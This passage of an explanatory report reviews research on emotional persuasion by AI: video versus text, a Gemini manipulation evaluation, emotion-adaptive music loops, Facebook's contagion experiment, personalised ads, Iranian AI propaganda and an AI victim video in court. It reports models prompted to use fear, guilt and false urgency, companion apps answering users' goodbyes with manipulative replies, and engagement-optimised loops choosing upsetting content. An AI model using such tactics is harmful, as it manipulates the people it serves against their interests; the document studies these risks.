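| Agreement with the message: text over nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average person's agreement with a message past that of about 4 per cent of other people. The largest advantage in persuasion for any clip was smaller than the smallest advantage in belief. The results varied little with age, party or political knowledge.

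Professional advertisements use music, faces and editing to move people. If these usually had a large effect on opinions, the videos should have beaten the transcripts by more. However, the clips weren't designed to test emotion, and the experiment can't show which features of video mattered.

Video's advantage over text is small in absolute terms, but it roughly doubled the effect of the political advertisements. Reading the transcript shifted opinions by 0.07 standard deviations, and watching the video shifted them by about 0.15. Video may also reach more people. Tappin told MIT News that a small advantage could add up quickly on platforms such as TikTok. If three times as many people watched a video as would have read the text, its total effect on opinion would be about six times as large. The experiment didn't measure this difference in reach, because participants had to pay attention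 to both formats.

In other respects, the experiment may have exaggerated video's advantage over text, because transcripts are dull to read and a good newspaper article might have been more persuasive. Wittenberg and colleagues also tested only authentic footage. If their result holds for generated footage too, the larger risk may be that viewers believe in events that never happened, rather than that they change their opinions. The charity's film would then do more to convince people that the invented child exists than to change their views on flood defences.

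### Persuasion by a chatbot

Recent experiments on AI persuasion are much larger than the CogenPVG study, but they mostly use text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, so the company was testing its own model.

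Participants considered a public policy, or a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. They rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model for at least five turns or read a set of cards. Both the cards and the model favoured one side. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. In others, they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

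Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion. They could sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment to donate, invest or try a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were invented, but participants didn't know that until the end. These percentages come from the published counts and odds ratios:

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
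| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed opinions about policy and finance much more often than the cards did. Its effects on behaviour were smaller, and the differences in donations and supplement trials were not statistically significant. Telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of replies with a manipulative tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but in most comparisons it did not significantly change the outcome. The exception was health, where only the model told to manipulate people got significantly more of them to change sides than the cards did.

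The model's appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction it was pushing. This seems to contradict Brader's finding that fear persuades, but Brader decided at random who saw the frightening advertisement, while Akbulut and colleagues looked at which tactics the model happened to use in each conversation. It may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting. Another AI model identified the tactics, and on difficult cases its labels matched human labels only 57 per cent of the time. A typed warning is also very different from discordant music, which viewers may not notice.

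We can learn little from these results about films like the charity's, because Akbulut and colleagues studied only text and deliberately excluded the use of AI to produce campaign material. They also found large differences between countries. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from Americans, or from 36 Chinese speakers, may not apply to everybody else.

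### How long the effects last and whether people act on them

Wittenberg and colleagues measured opinions immediately after each clip and noted that video's advantage might disappear over time. Experiments with chatbots suggest that much of the persuasive effect fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a leading AI model changed opinions more than well-prepared human experts did. The effects of both shrank substantially within months, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations at the follow-up.

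Effects also shrink outside the laboratory. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot worked arguments about a universal basic income into people's conversations over eight weeks. This would shift the vote on a basic income by an estimated 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). In an ordinary survey experiment, a single open conversation about the same policy had shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The two experiments differ in several ways, so it isn't clear whether the secrecy, the distractions of everyday use or something else explains the difference. People who watch a video for a researcher and answer questions straight afterwards are much more like the participants in the survey experiment.

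The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, had called for this kind of research. According to the report, some studies had found that AI's influence lasts, but researchers knew little about how it works under realistic conditions or what makes AI-generated content more or less manipulative. It also warned that tests of AI's persuasive ability could over- or underestimate its real effects. The basic income experiment seems to be a case of overestimation, at least for text.

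Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act may also require different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. The combinations that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that got the most people to act. In a second study, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.85) but not with behaviour (−0.16). Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign a petition.

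This doesn't fit the elaboration likelihood model well, because the model predicts that people act on opinions based on information. Feelings could still matter more for action than for opinion, which would be good news for the charity. But these were text conversations, not videos, and ruling out information as the main cause of action doesn't show that emotion is.

Research on health videos measures behaviour more directly, although people, not AI, made the videos. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* reports a randomised trial of obesity prevention advice for Dutch adults. People who received the video had a lower body mass index and consumed fewer calories than those who received neither version. Those who received the text also consumed fewer calories, but their body mass index was not significantly lower. Neither version made people exercise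 more. The video gave tailored advice and wasn't primarily meant to stir emotion, so the trial is better evidence for the effect of video than for the effect of emotion.

Stories can change feelings without changing behaviour. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos* describes research in which a narrative about influenza did more than plain information to change how threatening people thought the disease was. The narrative was no better at changing their intentions or behaviour, possibly because it emphasised how flu spreads between people rather than what vaccination could do about it. Brader notes a similar pattern in decades of research on health campaigns, where frightening messages work best when they give people something they can do about the danger. For the charity, the scene that explains what a donation buys may therefore matter more than another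 shot of the crying child.

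## What changes when a system adapts the content to a person's reactions?

In closed-loop adaptation, a system measures a person's reaction and uses it to choose or generate what that person receives next. The charity's film is meant to make viewers feel pity, but its scenes stay the same however they react. An adaptive version could detect signs of boredom after ten seconds and switch to a different scene.

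### How the loop works

The loop has four steps:

1. A sensor or an app records a reaction, such as a heart rate, a facial expression, a typed reply or the moment someone stops watching.
2. The system estimates the person's state, often as a valence and an arousal.
3. It chooses or generates the next piece of content.
4. It records the reaction to that content and starts again.

In the third step, a simple system could calculate a distance for each option:

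D = (v − V)² + (a − A)²

Here v and a are the person's predicted valence and arousal after the content, and V and A are the target values. The system picks the option with the smallest D.

Suppose a woman comes home tense, and her phone estimates her valence at −0.4 and her arousal at 0.6. She has asked for help to calm down, so the target is a valence of 0.4 and an arousal of −0.4. The system has three clips to choose from, with invented numbers:

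| Clip | Expected valence | Expected arousal | D | Expected watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow piano over a quiet river | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.18 | 50 seconds |
| Dance music over a street party | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.22 | 70 seconds |
| News report about a flood | −0.6 | 0.8 | 2.44 | 110 seconds |

The system plays the river clip. Afterwards it estimates her valence at −0.1 and her arousal at 0.2, which is calmer than before but less calm than it predicted. It can then predict a smaller effect from that clip and choose again.

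If the company replaces the emotional target with watch time, the system will play the flood report, which it predicts will leave her furthest from calm. A small penalty for upsetting people may not change that choice. If the company subtracts ten seconds of watch time for each unit of D, the flood report still scores about 86 seconds and the river about 48. The system will choose the river only if the penalty is more than about 27 seconds per unit.

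A system can also approach its target gradually. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, set each new target partway between the listener's estimated state and the final goal:

next target = current state + α × (final target − current state)

With α at 0.5, the woman's next target would be a valence of 0.15 and an arousal of −0.1. If she reached each target exactly, the gap would halve every round, leaving an eighth of the original after three rounds. Music therapists use a similar technique, the iso-principle, in which they start with music that matches a person's mood and gradually change the music.

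### Systems meant to help

MindMelody generates music to relieve stress. The listener wears electrodes that record the brain's electrical activity (EEG), and a decoder estimates valence and arousal from the signal. A language model then plans the tempo, texture and loudness, drawing on about 1,000 entries from music-therapy guidelines and research. A music model generates ten seconds of audio from the plan, and a new EEG reading starts the next round.

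In a pilot study, each participant tried MindMelody and three alternatives without knowing which was which. Estimated valence rose by 0.22 with MindMelody, 0.18 with a human-selected playlist and 0.10 with music generated from text alone. Participants rated MindMelody slightly more helpful than the playlist (4.18 versus 4.01 out of 5) but less natural.

The valence figures came from EEG, the same kind of signal that steered the music, so the system may have learned to change its own estimate without improving how people felt. The helpfulness ratings don't have this problem, but the difference in them is small. Zhang and colleagues say the pilot doesn't establish that MindMelody works as a therapy.

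In *Enhancing Emotion Regulation in Mental Disorder Treatment*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a similar loop for people with mental disorders. One model recognises the person's emotion, and another generates music to regulate it. They present the system as a demonstration and tested its recognition accuracy, its music quality and how it operates as a whole. Finding out whether patients get better would require a clinical trial.

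Doctors at a Beijing hospital plan to collect that kind of evidence. *Development and Evaluation of Individualized Music Therapy for Common Mental Disorders* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the efficacy, safety and brain mechanisms of AI-enabled music in adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or insomnia.

Other designs are mainly proposals. *Emotion Regulation Strategies and the Innovative Design of AIGC Interactive Healing Images* (Wen, Shu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that would read a user's face, voice and heart rate, show relaxing pictures to tense people and inspiring ones to people in low spirits, and then keep monitoring them. The paper reports no user test.

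*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Powered Audiovisual Personalization on Learner Emotion* (Wang, Deng and Ali, 2025) describes a working prototype of Whisper, a study aid that relies on students to monitor their own reactions. A student types "a peaceful mountain cabin at sunset" or draws a sketch, and AI models turn it into a background picture. The student can add a mood, such as "serene", and a music model composes something to match. A timer stops the music when the study session ends. If the result is distracting, the student changes it or chooses silence.

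Whisper's designers deliberately left out hidden mood detection, which the law restricts in some settings. They planned to evaluate the system with eye tracking, facial expression analysis, a quiz and interviews, but had no user data when they wrote the paper. It is therefore still unknown whether matching pictures and music help anyone study.

### What controlled studies have found

People often feel better after listening to music that doesn't adapt to them. *Emotional regulation and music engagement*, a meta-analysis of 46 studies with 3,740 participants, found that music programmes were consistently associated with better emotion regulation and fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. To show that adaptation adds a benefit, a study therefore needs to compare the adaptive system with ordinary music, not just with silence.

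Few studies compare adaptive content with content from the same system when it ignores the person's reactions. *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions* (Jin, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, half of them with 22 participants or fewer. Ten used a closed loop, and three used a generative model trained on music. Only one, with 20 healthy people, combined generated music with real-time brain sensing. The music brought people closer to the target emotion than music from the same generator without their brain signals, but the researchers also used EEG to judge success.

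The best way to test a feedback loop is to change only the feedback. In one study in Jin's review, ten adults listened to classical music with added noise that became quieter as their alpha waves, a brain rhythm often linked with relaxation, grew stronger. In another phase, the same people heard noise that changed at random. Their alpha waves were stronger with the real feedback, which is good evidence that the loop affected this brain rhythm but doesn't show that their feelings changed.

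The review's controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 include larger ones, but they answer other questions:

| What people received | Participants | Comparison | Result | Why it doesn't settle the value of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music made from their own brain activity | 70 | Favourite music or silence | Only this music significantly reduced the anxiety researchers induced | The music was fixed in advance |
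| Songs updated every 20 seconds to evoke nostalgia | 33 | Songs ranked least nostalgic | More nostalgia and well-being | The comparison songs were the worst available |
| An adaptive music programme lasting 12 weeks | 500 | A programme without personalisation | 25% greater reduction in stress | The programme had several components |
| AI music that adapted to road conditions in a driving simulator | Not reported | Fixed music or silence | Better spatial memory | The music responded to the road and not to the driver's feelings |

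Eight of the 21 studies could separate the effect of an algorithm from the effect of hearing music, and the results of all eight favoured the algorithm. That is encouraging, but no other team has repeated any of the findings. None of the studies measured whether participants expected the technology to help, though someone who hears that a computer is composing music from her brainwaves has good reason to expect it to. Jin rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome.

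### When the system misreads someone

Faces, voices and bodies are uncertain evidence of what a person feels. People smile out of politeness, raise their voices in noisy rooms and breathe faster when they climb stairs. *BREATH* (2025) describes a music generator that measures heart and breathing rates by radar. In trials, some people breathed meditatively and others walked in place. Faster breathing led to faster, more intense music, but the radar readings can't show whether a person is excited or exercising.

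Brain signals are also hard to read. *A Minimalist Brain-Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (2026) describes a system that used two forehead electrodes to measure frontal alpha asymmetry, a difference in alpha waves between the left and right sides of the brain that some researchers treat as a sign of pleasant or unpleasant feeling. The team concluded that this signal has serious limitations for steering music. The results also depended on whether users were musicians or had trained as actors.

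MindMelody's decoder classified valence correctly 76.8 per cent of the time and arousal 72.4 per cent. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, it gets both right about 56 per cent of the time. The exact valence and arousal values it estimates, which steer the music, are less reliable, scoring 0.43 and 0.39 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with people's own ratings.

Using several signals may help. *Wearable Music2Emotion* (2025) tested a headband that records EEG and changes in blood oxygen while people listen to AI-generated music. But sensor readings can still differ from what people report feeling. In the nostalgia study, younger adults reported feeling more nostalgic with the songs chosen for them, but the decoder detected no significant difference.

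An error matters more in a feedback loop because it affects what happens next. *AI-driven music intervention based on five-tone theory for anxiety* (Xu and Li, 2025) describes its system's rules in enough detail to work through an example. Anxious students wore wristbands that measured their skin conductance and variations in their heartbeat. Every 30 seconds, the system checked for signs of tension, such as a rise in skin conductance of more than 0.1 microsiemens above the student's baseline. If it found one, it cut the tempo by 5 per cent, simplified the melody and made the high instruments quieter.

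The average baseline was 4.1 microsiemens, so a rise of about 2 per cent was enough to slow the music. Suppose a student is calm but sweating because the room is warm. The system treats the sweat as a sign of tension and slows the music, then slows it again because she is still sweating. After ten checks, which take five minutes, the tempo could fall from 80 beats per minute to 48. If the slow music then irritates her, the system's mistake will have made her tense.

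The 40 students' average anxiety score fell from 18.2 to 11.5 after one 20-minute session. However, the study had no comparison group, and Xu and Li warn that the effect is probably inflated. Sitting for 20 minutes with headphones on might have calmed the students anyway.

Random errors partly cancel out over many rounds, but a consistent error doesn't. If a sensor always reads arousal 0.3 too high and the target is −0.4, the loop will settle when the person's true arousal is −0.7. She may be half asleep by then, but the sensor will read −0.4, exactly on target. Only a separate check, such as asking her how she feels, can reveal the mistake.

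### The Facebook experiment

A platform can observe what people do, so it doesn't need to read their faces or brainwaves. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results of a January 2012 experiment in which Facebook tested whether changing the emotional tone of people's News Feeds would change what they wrote. The experiment came before modern generative AI and only filtered posts that people's friends had written.

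Facebook's experiment lasted a week and involved 689,003 people. Facebook left out some posts containing at least one positive word from some users' feeds, and some posts with negative words from others'. Each of these posts had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out each time the feed was viewed, depending on the user. For two control groups, Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random.

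| Posts that Facebook reduced | Change in positive words people wrote | Change in negative words people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

These effects are tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations. People who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so seeing fewer positive posts led to roughly one fewer positive word per week for every five people. With so many participants, even a difference this small was statistically significant.

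The researchers concluded that emotions spread through the network without people being aware of it. But counting words is an indirect way to measure feelings, since someone may tone down a cheerful post because friends seem gloomy, without feeling gloomy herself. The change in how much people wrote was larger, with those who saw fewer positive posts writing about 3 per cent fewer words overall. A platform that wanted people to post more would therefore have a reason to show them emotional content, whatever the effect on their mood.

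The paper caused an outcry. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, identifies two main objections. Participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service, and the study had received no meaningful outside ethical review. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, defended the research in a post quoted in The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014). He wrote that the company cared about its emotional impact, wanted to investigate the worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and was concerned that negative posts might drive people away from Facebook.

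The researchers had argued that accepting Facebook's data policy counted as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked or studied, had decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that a private company had no duty to follow the US rules for research on people, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

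Researchers can study the same question without altering anyone's feed. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed what a sample of Twitter users saw and wrote during a week in 2014. This approach gives weaker evidence about cause, because friends often share interests and react to the same events.

### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. Many earn money from subscriptions and advertising, so longer conversations can be profitable. Users often tell a companion they are leaving, which gives the app a clear signal to respond to.

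*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six apps responded to 200 goodbyes each. A language model played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were emotionally manipulative by the paper's definition, with rates from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none, so such replies are not inevitable in a companion app.

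The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion gave each person one of six replies, and the person could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
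|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral or friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

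All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than a friendly goodbye did, but not because people were enjoying themselves. The hint made them curious, and anger helped to explain why people wrote more after all five replies. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one suggested talking again after eight o'clock.

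The hint kept people longest without significantly increasing their intention to quit, whereas the begging and the imaginary restraint carried a clear commercial risk. A company that tracked only lost customers would have little reason to remove the hint, and a system that learned from conversation length might come to use it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

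The study is limited evidence about closed loops. The experimental replies were fixed in advance, and the audit doesn't show whether the apps learned their replies from users' behaviour or their designers wrote them. The participants had no prior relationship with the companion, and the study covered only text. The most effective reply worked by withholding information, so its success is better evidence about curiosity than about sadness or guilt.

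### Video advertisements made for one person

Advertisers can already generate a different video for each customer. Kapoor and Kumar (*Frontiers*, 2025) tested this with an Indian company that sells environmentally friendly products. They randomly assigned 21,328 existing customers to three groups and sent them advertisements on WhatsApp (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?*, 2025).

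One group received videos in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador greeted customers by name and recommended something based on their purchases. For example, a woman who had bought dishwashing liquid heard about a new range of cleaning sheets. Another group received personalised pictures with text, and the rest all received the same general video. The company's marketing team controlled the messages, and AI produced the videos.

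The share of people who clicked was 9.4 percentage points higher for the personalised videos than for the personalised pictures, and 6.5 points higher than for the general video. The 6.5-point difference is a rough estimate of the gain from personalisation, and the 9.4-point difference is a rough estimate of the gain from video. The general video also beat the personalised pictures by 2.9 points (9.4 minus 6.5), so the format seems to have mattered at least as much as the personal message.

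Neither figure measures a gain from emotion. The researchers didn't compare a moving version with a neutral one, and they tailored the videos to what people had bought, not to how they felt. To separate the effect of personal details from the effect of emotion, they would need four videos, one for each combination of personal or generic content and emotional or neutral music and delivery. They would also need to measure purchases, since people may have clicked only because they were surprised to hear a video say their name. Each customer saw only one advertisement, and the novelty could wear off.

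The experiment also had no feedback loop, because the customer's reaction didn't change the next video. *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding one. A system would generate a video for each viewer instead of selecting from a few finished advertisements. It would then use feedback to revise the video over successive showings, continuing the story from one to the next. Cost is unlikely to prevent this. Kapoor and Kumar estimate that 100,000 personalised videos would cost about $220,000 with AI, compared with $12 million without it.

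With such a system, the charity could learn that one viewer skips the crying child but watches the rebuilt house to the end, and send him more hopeful videos. It could also learn that another viewer gives only when she feels guilty, and keep making her feel guilty.

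## What happened when such content was used in a war and in a courtroom?

During the war between the United States and Iran in March 2026, AI-generated videos in which Lego-style figures mocked Donald Trump drew tens of millions of views. Ten months earlier, a judge in Arizona had watched an AI-generated video of a dead man just before sentencing his killer. These videos reached people outside a laboratory who had real decisions to make, though none of them adapted to its viewers. We have view counts for the war videos and a record of what the judge said and did, but no comparison group for either.

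### Toy figures, slogans and rap

Explosive Media, a Tehran-based outlet, makes the Lego-style videos. In one of them, a toy Trump is eager for war while a catchy rap song calls him a loser. 404 Media, a technology news site, reports that most of the group's videos feature the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and blood. Kelsey Atherton of the Center for International Policy told the site that the Iranian videos also link Epstein to the victims of Minab, where a strike killed children at a school. Atherton also pointed to the videos' heavy emphasis on missiles and revenge, and to a "cartoonish antisemitism".

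Viewers see a president reduced to a toy and hear the insult in the lyrics, set to a beat that makes it easy to repeat. The toys and catchy tune are fun while the blood and missiles are frightening, so the channels match in arousal but not in valence. MoodSmith's annotators would have given such a match only half a point. But the mismatch probably makes the video mockery rather than horror, as with the cheerful jingle over the drowned resort. It may also get people to watch violence they would scroll past in real footage.

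Lego propaganda is older than these tools. In 2020, a Chinese short film called "Once Upon a Virus" used Lego figures to mock the American response to Covid-19. According to 404 Media, a government's supporters can now make such films and put them in front of the enemy's public faster and on a larger scale. In earlier wars, pamphlets and radio broadcasts aimed at American soldiers rarely reached people back home.

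404 Media didn't know which tools Explosive Media used, so it is unclear whether one model made the picture and the sound together. A small clue is that *Explosive Media*, a report by the Canadian government's Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM Canada), which tracks foreign information operations, lists Spotify and SoundCloud among the platforms the group joined. The group therefore probably has the songs as separate tracks, and people can listen to them without the pictures.

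### How many people watched, and who was behind the videos

RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users worldwide viewed the videos in March 2026. It puts the likely total at 200 million, because platforms often removed the videos for breaking their rules, which would have lowered the count. The report doesn't explain how it reached the larger number, so the 83 million figure is more reliable.

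Even that figure is ambiguous, because RRM Canada calls it "users" in one place and "views" in another. If 83 million is the number of views and the average viewer watched five videos, only 16.6 million people saw them.

About 4 per cent of the views came from accounts located in Iran or Russia. Some people there may have hidden their location, but most of the audience was probably elsewhere. RRM Canada concludes that Iranian and Russian state media did little to keep the videos spreading. They may still have helped at the start, because state-controlled accounts, including that of the Russian broadcaster RT, promoted the first Lego-style video on X within 12 hours of its release. If a platform recommends posts that do well early, a few thousand views on the first day can lead to millions from other countries later.

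RRM Canada writes in its summary that it has "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state. The evidence concerns one man, who hosted more than 20 of Explosive Media's Farsi videos and strongly resembles someone Instagram listed as a collaborator on one of the Lego-style videos. That collaborator worked on Saeed Jalili's social media team during Jalili's 2024 presidential campaign. Jalili represents Iran's Supreme Leader on the country's Supreme National Security Council. In June 2025, the collaborator appeared on Jalili's Telegram account and told subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media.

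Later in the report, RRM Canada more cautiously calls the outlet "likely linked" to Jalili, which fits the evidence better. A shared collaborator and a public endorsement are good reasons to suspect a connection, but they don't show that the state ordered or paid for the videos. Explosive Media denies any link to the state and presents itself as an independent outlet that depends on cryptocurrency donations from its audience.

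### Why the views don't show persuasion

A view count shows only that a video played, not whether the viewer laughed, got angry, watched to the end or changed their mind about the war. Many viewers may have disliked Trump already. Others may have seen the videos in news coverage, since the BBC, CNN and The New York Times all covered them and the British channel GB News posted one on TikTok. If 83 million people watched, the view count would be the same whether the videos changed the minds of one in 100 (830,000 people) or one in 10,000 (8,300 people).

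404 Media argues that Iran's videos were "resonating" with Americans while the White House's were not, and cites a Pew poll in which 61 per cent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the conflict. But the same article mentions soaring petrol prices, a falling stock market and long queues at airports, which could explain that disapproval on their own. The war's unpopularity may even have helped the videos spread, by making people keener to share jokes about it. Professional political advertisements shifted opinions only slightly in persuasion experiments, which is another reason to doubt that the videos changed many minds.

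It is also tempting to credit the jump in views to the combination of animation, slogans and rap, because Explosive Media had attracted little attention before it started using them. But almost everything else changed too:

| | From June 2025 | From March 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Farsi | English, with some Farsi videos on Telegram |
| On screen | Human hosts | Lego-style figures |
| Subject | The "12 Day War" of June 2025 | The war between the US and Iran |
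| Platforms | Telegram and Instagram | Also TikTok, Threads, Bluesky and others |
| Early promotion | None reported | Russian and Iranian state accounts on X |
| Audience | Few views | At least 83 million views in the first month |

Switching to English would have given the group a much larger potential audience even if its hosts had kept talking to the camera. People everywhere were also looking for news of the war. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which RRM Canada cites, credits humour and the targeting of people who don't follow politics and would otherwise have skipped content about a war. 404 Media emphasises that nearly everyone recognises Lego, whereas the White House's memes about *Grand Theft Auto* and *Call of Duty* make sense mainly to people who know the games. These explanations are all plausible, but nobody has tested them against each other.

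The wider Iranian campaign suggests that the mix of Lego and rap wasn't essential to drawing a large audience. RRM Canada cites an estimate by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, that Iran's AI-driven operations as a whole likely drew more than a billion views in the first month. Those operations also included videos in the styles of Minecraft and Pixar. Familiar characters, jokes and a widely followed war may have been enough.

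Explosive Media kept publishing in Farsi on Telegram, sometimes with Lego-style figures and sometimes with human hosts. Comparing view counts for the two kinds of video might provide a partial test, since the language, platform and war would be the same. RRM Canada doesn't report that comparison. Even if the Lego-style videos got more views, that wouldn't show whether the match between music and pictures contributed.

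### A dead man addresses the court

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, at a traffic light in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter in 2025 at his second trial, which was held because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone before the first.

In Arizona, a victim's relatives can make victim impact statements before sentencing, telling the judge how the crime has affected them. According to *After an Arizona man was shot* (Kim, 2025), Pelkey's sister Stacey Wales spent two years collecting ideas for hers but got stuck when she tried to write it. She hadn't forgiven Horcasitas, but she was sure her brother would have, so she wrote a statement in his voice instead.

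Her husband and his business partner had a few days to turn it into a video. They had made similar videos of dead company founders for corporate clients, according to Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*. Using several AI tools, they worked from a recording of Pelkey about four and a half minutes long and the photograph from his funeral. They removed the sunglasses from his hat, trimmed his beard because it was causing technical problems, and added a laugh. The finished video ran nearly four minutes and included real footage of him.

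Wales wrote all the words herself, so AI supplied only the moving face and the voice. Kim and Martinson both describe the video in detail, and neither mentions music. A slideshow of photographs played during other people's statements, but the video itself may have had no music. The case is therefore evidence about matching a face, a voice and a script, but provides little evidence about adding a soundtrack.

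At the hearing on May 1, 2025, Wales was the last of ten people to speak, and she played the video. The figure in it began by explaining that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". Later it told Horcasitas that "in another life, we probably could have been friends", and that it believed in forgiveness and in a God who forgives.

Wales told Martinson that she deliberately didn't make the figure forgive Horcasitas, because that was a personal choice for her brother to make. The script carefully stated what Pelkey had believed, but Todd Lang, the judge deciding the sentence, took it as an act of forgiveness. He said he loved the video and felt it was genuine, and he praised Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas". Lang might have drawn the same conclusion if Wales had read the script aloud, but a lifelike face speaking directly to Horcasitas probably made it easier.

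A few people in the room cried softly, and Wales's 14-year-old son thanked her because he had needed to hear from his uncle one last time. Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, remembered thinking, "This is cringe." He didn't object, and later said he had no grounds to, because victims have so much freedom in what they present.

Wales said in PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) that the family's "goal was to make the judge cry" and that they also wanted to humanise her brother. In an Associated Press story carried by The Akron Legal News after the appeal, she described humanising him as her only goal. The two aims are hard to separate, since a judge who comes to see the victim as a person may also feel more strongly about his death.

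### A message of forgiveness and a longer sentence

Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter and remarked that this was more than the state had asked for. Sources differ on how much more. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*, citing a local television station, says the sentence was a year longer than prosecutors had sought. WOKV also puts the request at 9.5 years, but Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) puts it at nine. The defence had asked for seven.

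The comparison applies only to the manslaughter charge. Martinson reports that Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangerment, and that prosecutors wanted him to serve the two sentences one after the other. Lang let him serve them at the same time, so his total prison time would be shorter than prosecutors had requested.

If the video had influenced Lang through its message of forgiveness, it should have led to a shorter sentence. Lang noted that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence", then imposed the longest term open to him. One explanation is that the message mattered less than the impression it gave of Pelkey, whose death looked worse the more generous and likeable he seemed. If so, Lang recognised one emotion in the video, forgiveness, but a different one affected his decision.

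Arizona judges weigh aggravating factors, which make a crime more serious, against mitigating factors, which make it less serious. Prosecutors had filed no aggravating factors. Lamm argued that Judge Lang found three mitigating factors and then in effect used the video to cancel them out. But the video may not have affected the sentence. Lang had heard nine other speakers, received nearly 50 written statements and listened to an angry family demand the maximum. The 10.5 years was also the presumptive term, the standard sentence from which a judge can depart.

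### Why the appeals court vacated the sentence

Horcasitas appealed on the day of his sentencing. Both sides filed their main arguments in the first half of 2026, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals docket for *State v. Horcasitas* (2026). On September 30, three judges upheld the conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new sentencing. They noted that no Arizona case had dealt with the use of an AI-generated depiction of a victim as impact evidence.

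Because Lamm hadn't objected at the hearing, the court looked only for fundamental error, meaning a mistake serious enough to undermine the fairness of the proceeding. It started from *State v. Rose*, a case about photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) explains that those photographs had come close to the line between informing a judge and prejudicing him. But they recorded something that had happened. The court held that the video of Pelkey crossed the line because it "does not reflect actual events" and came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister".

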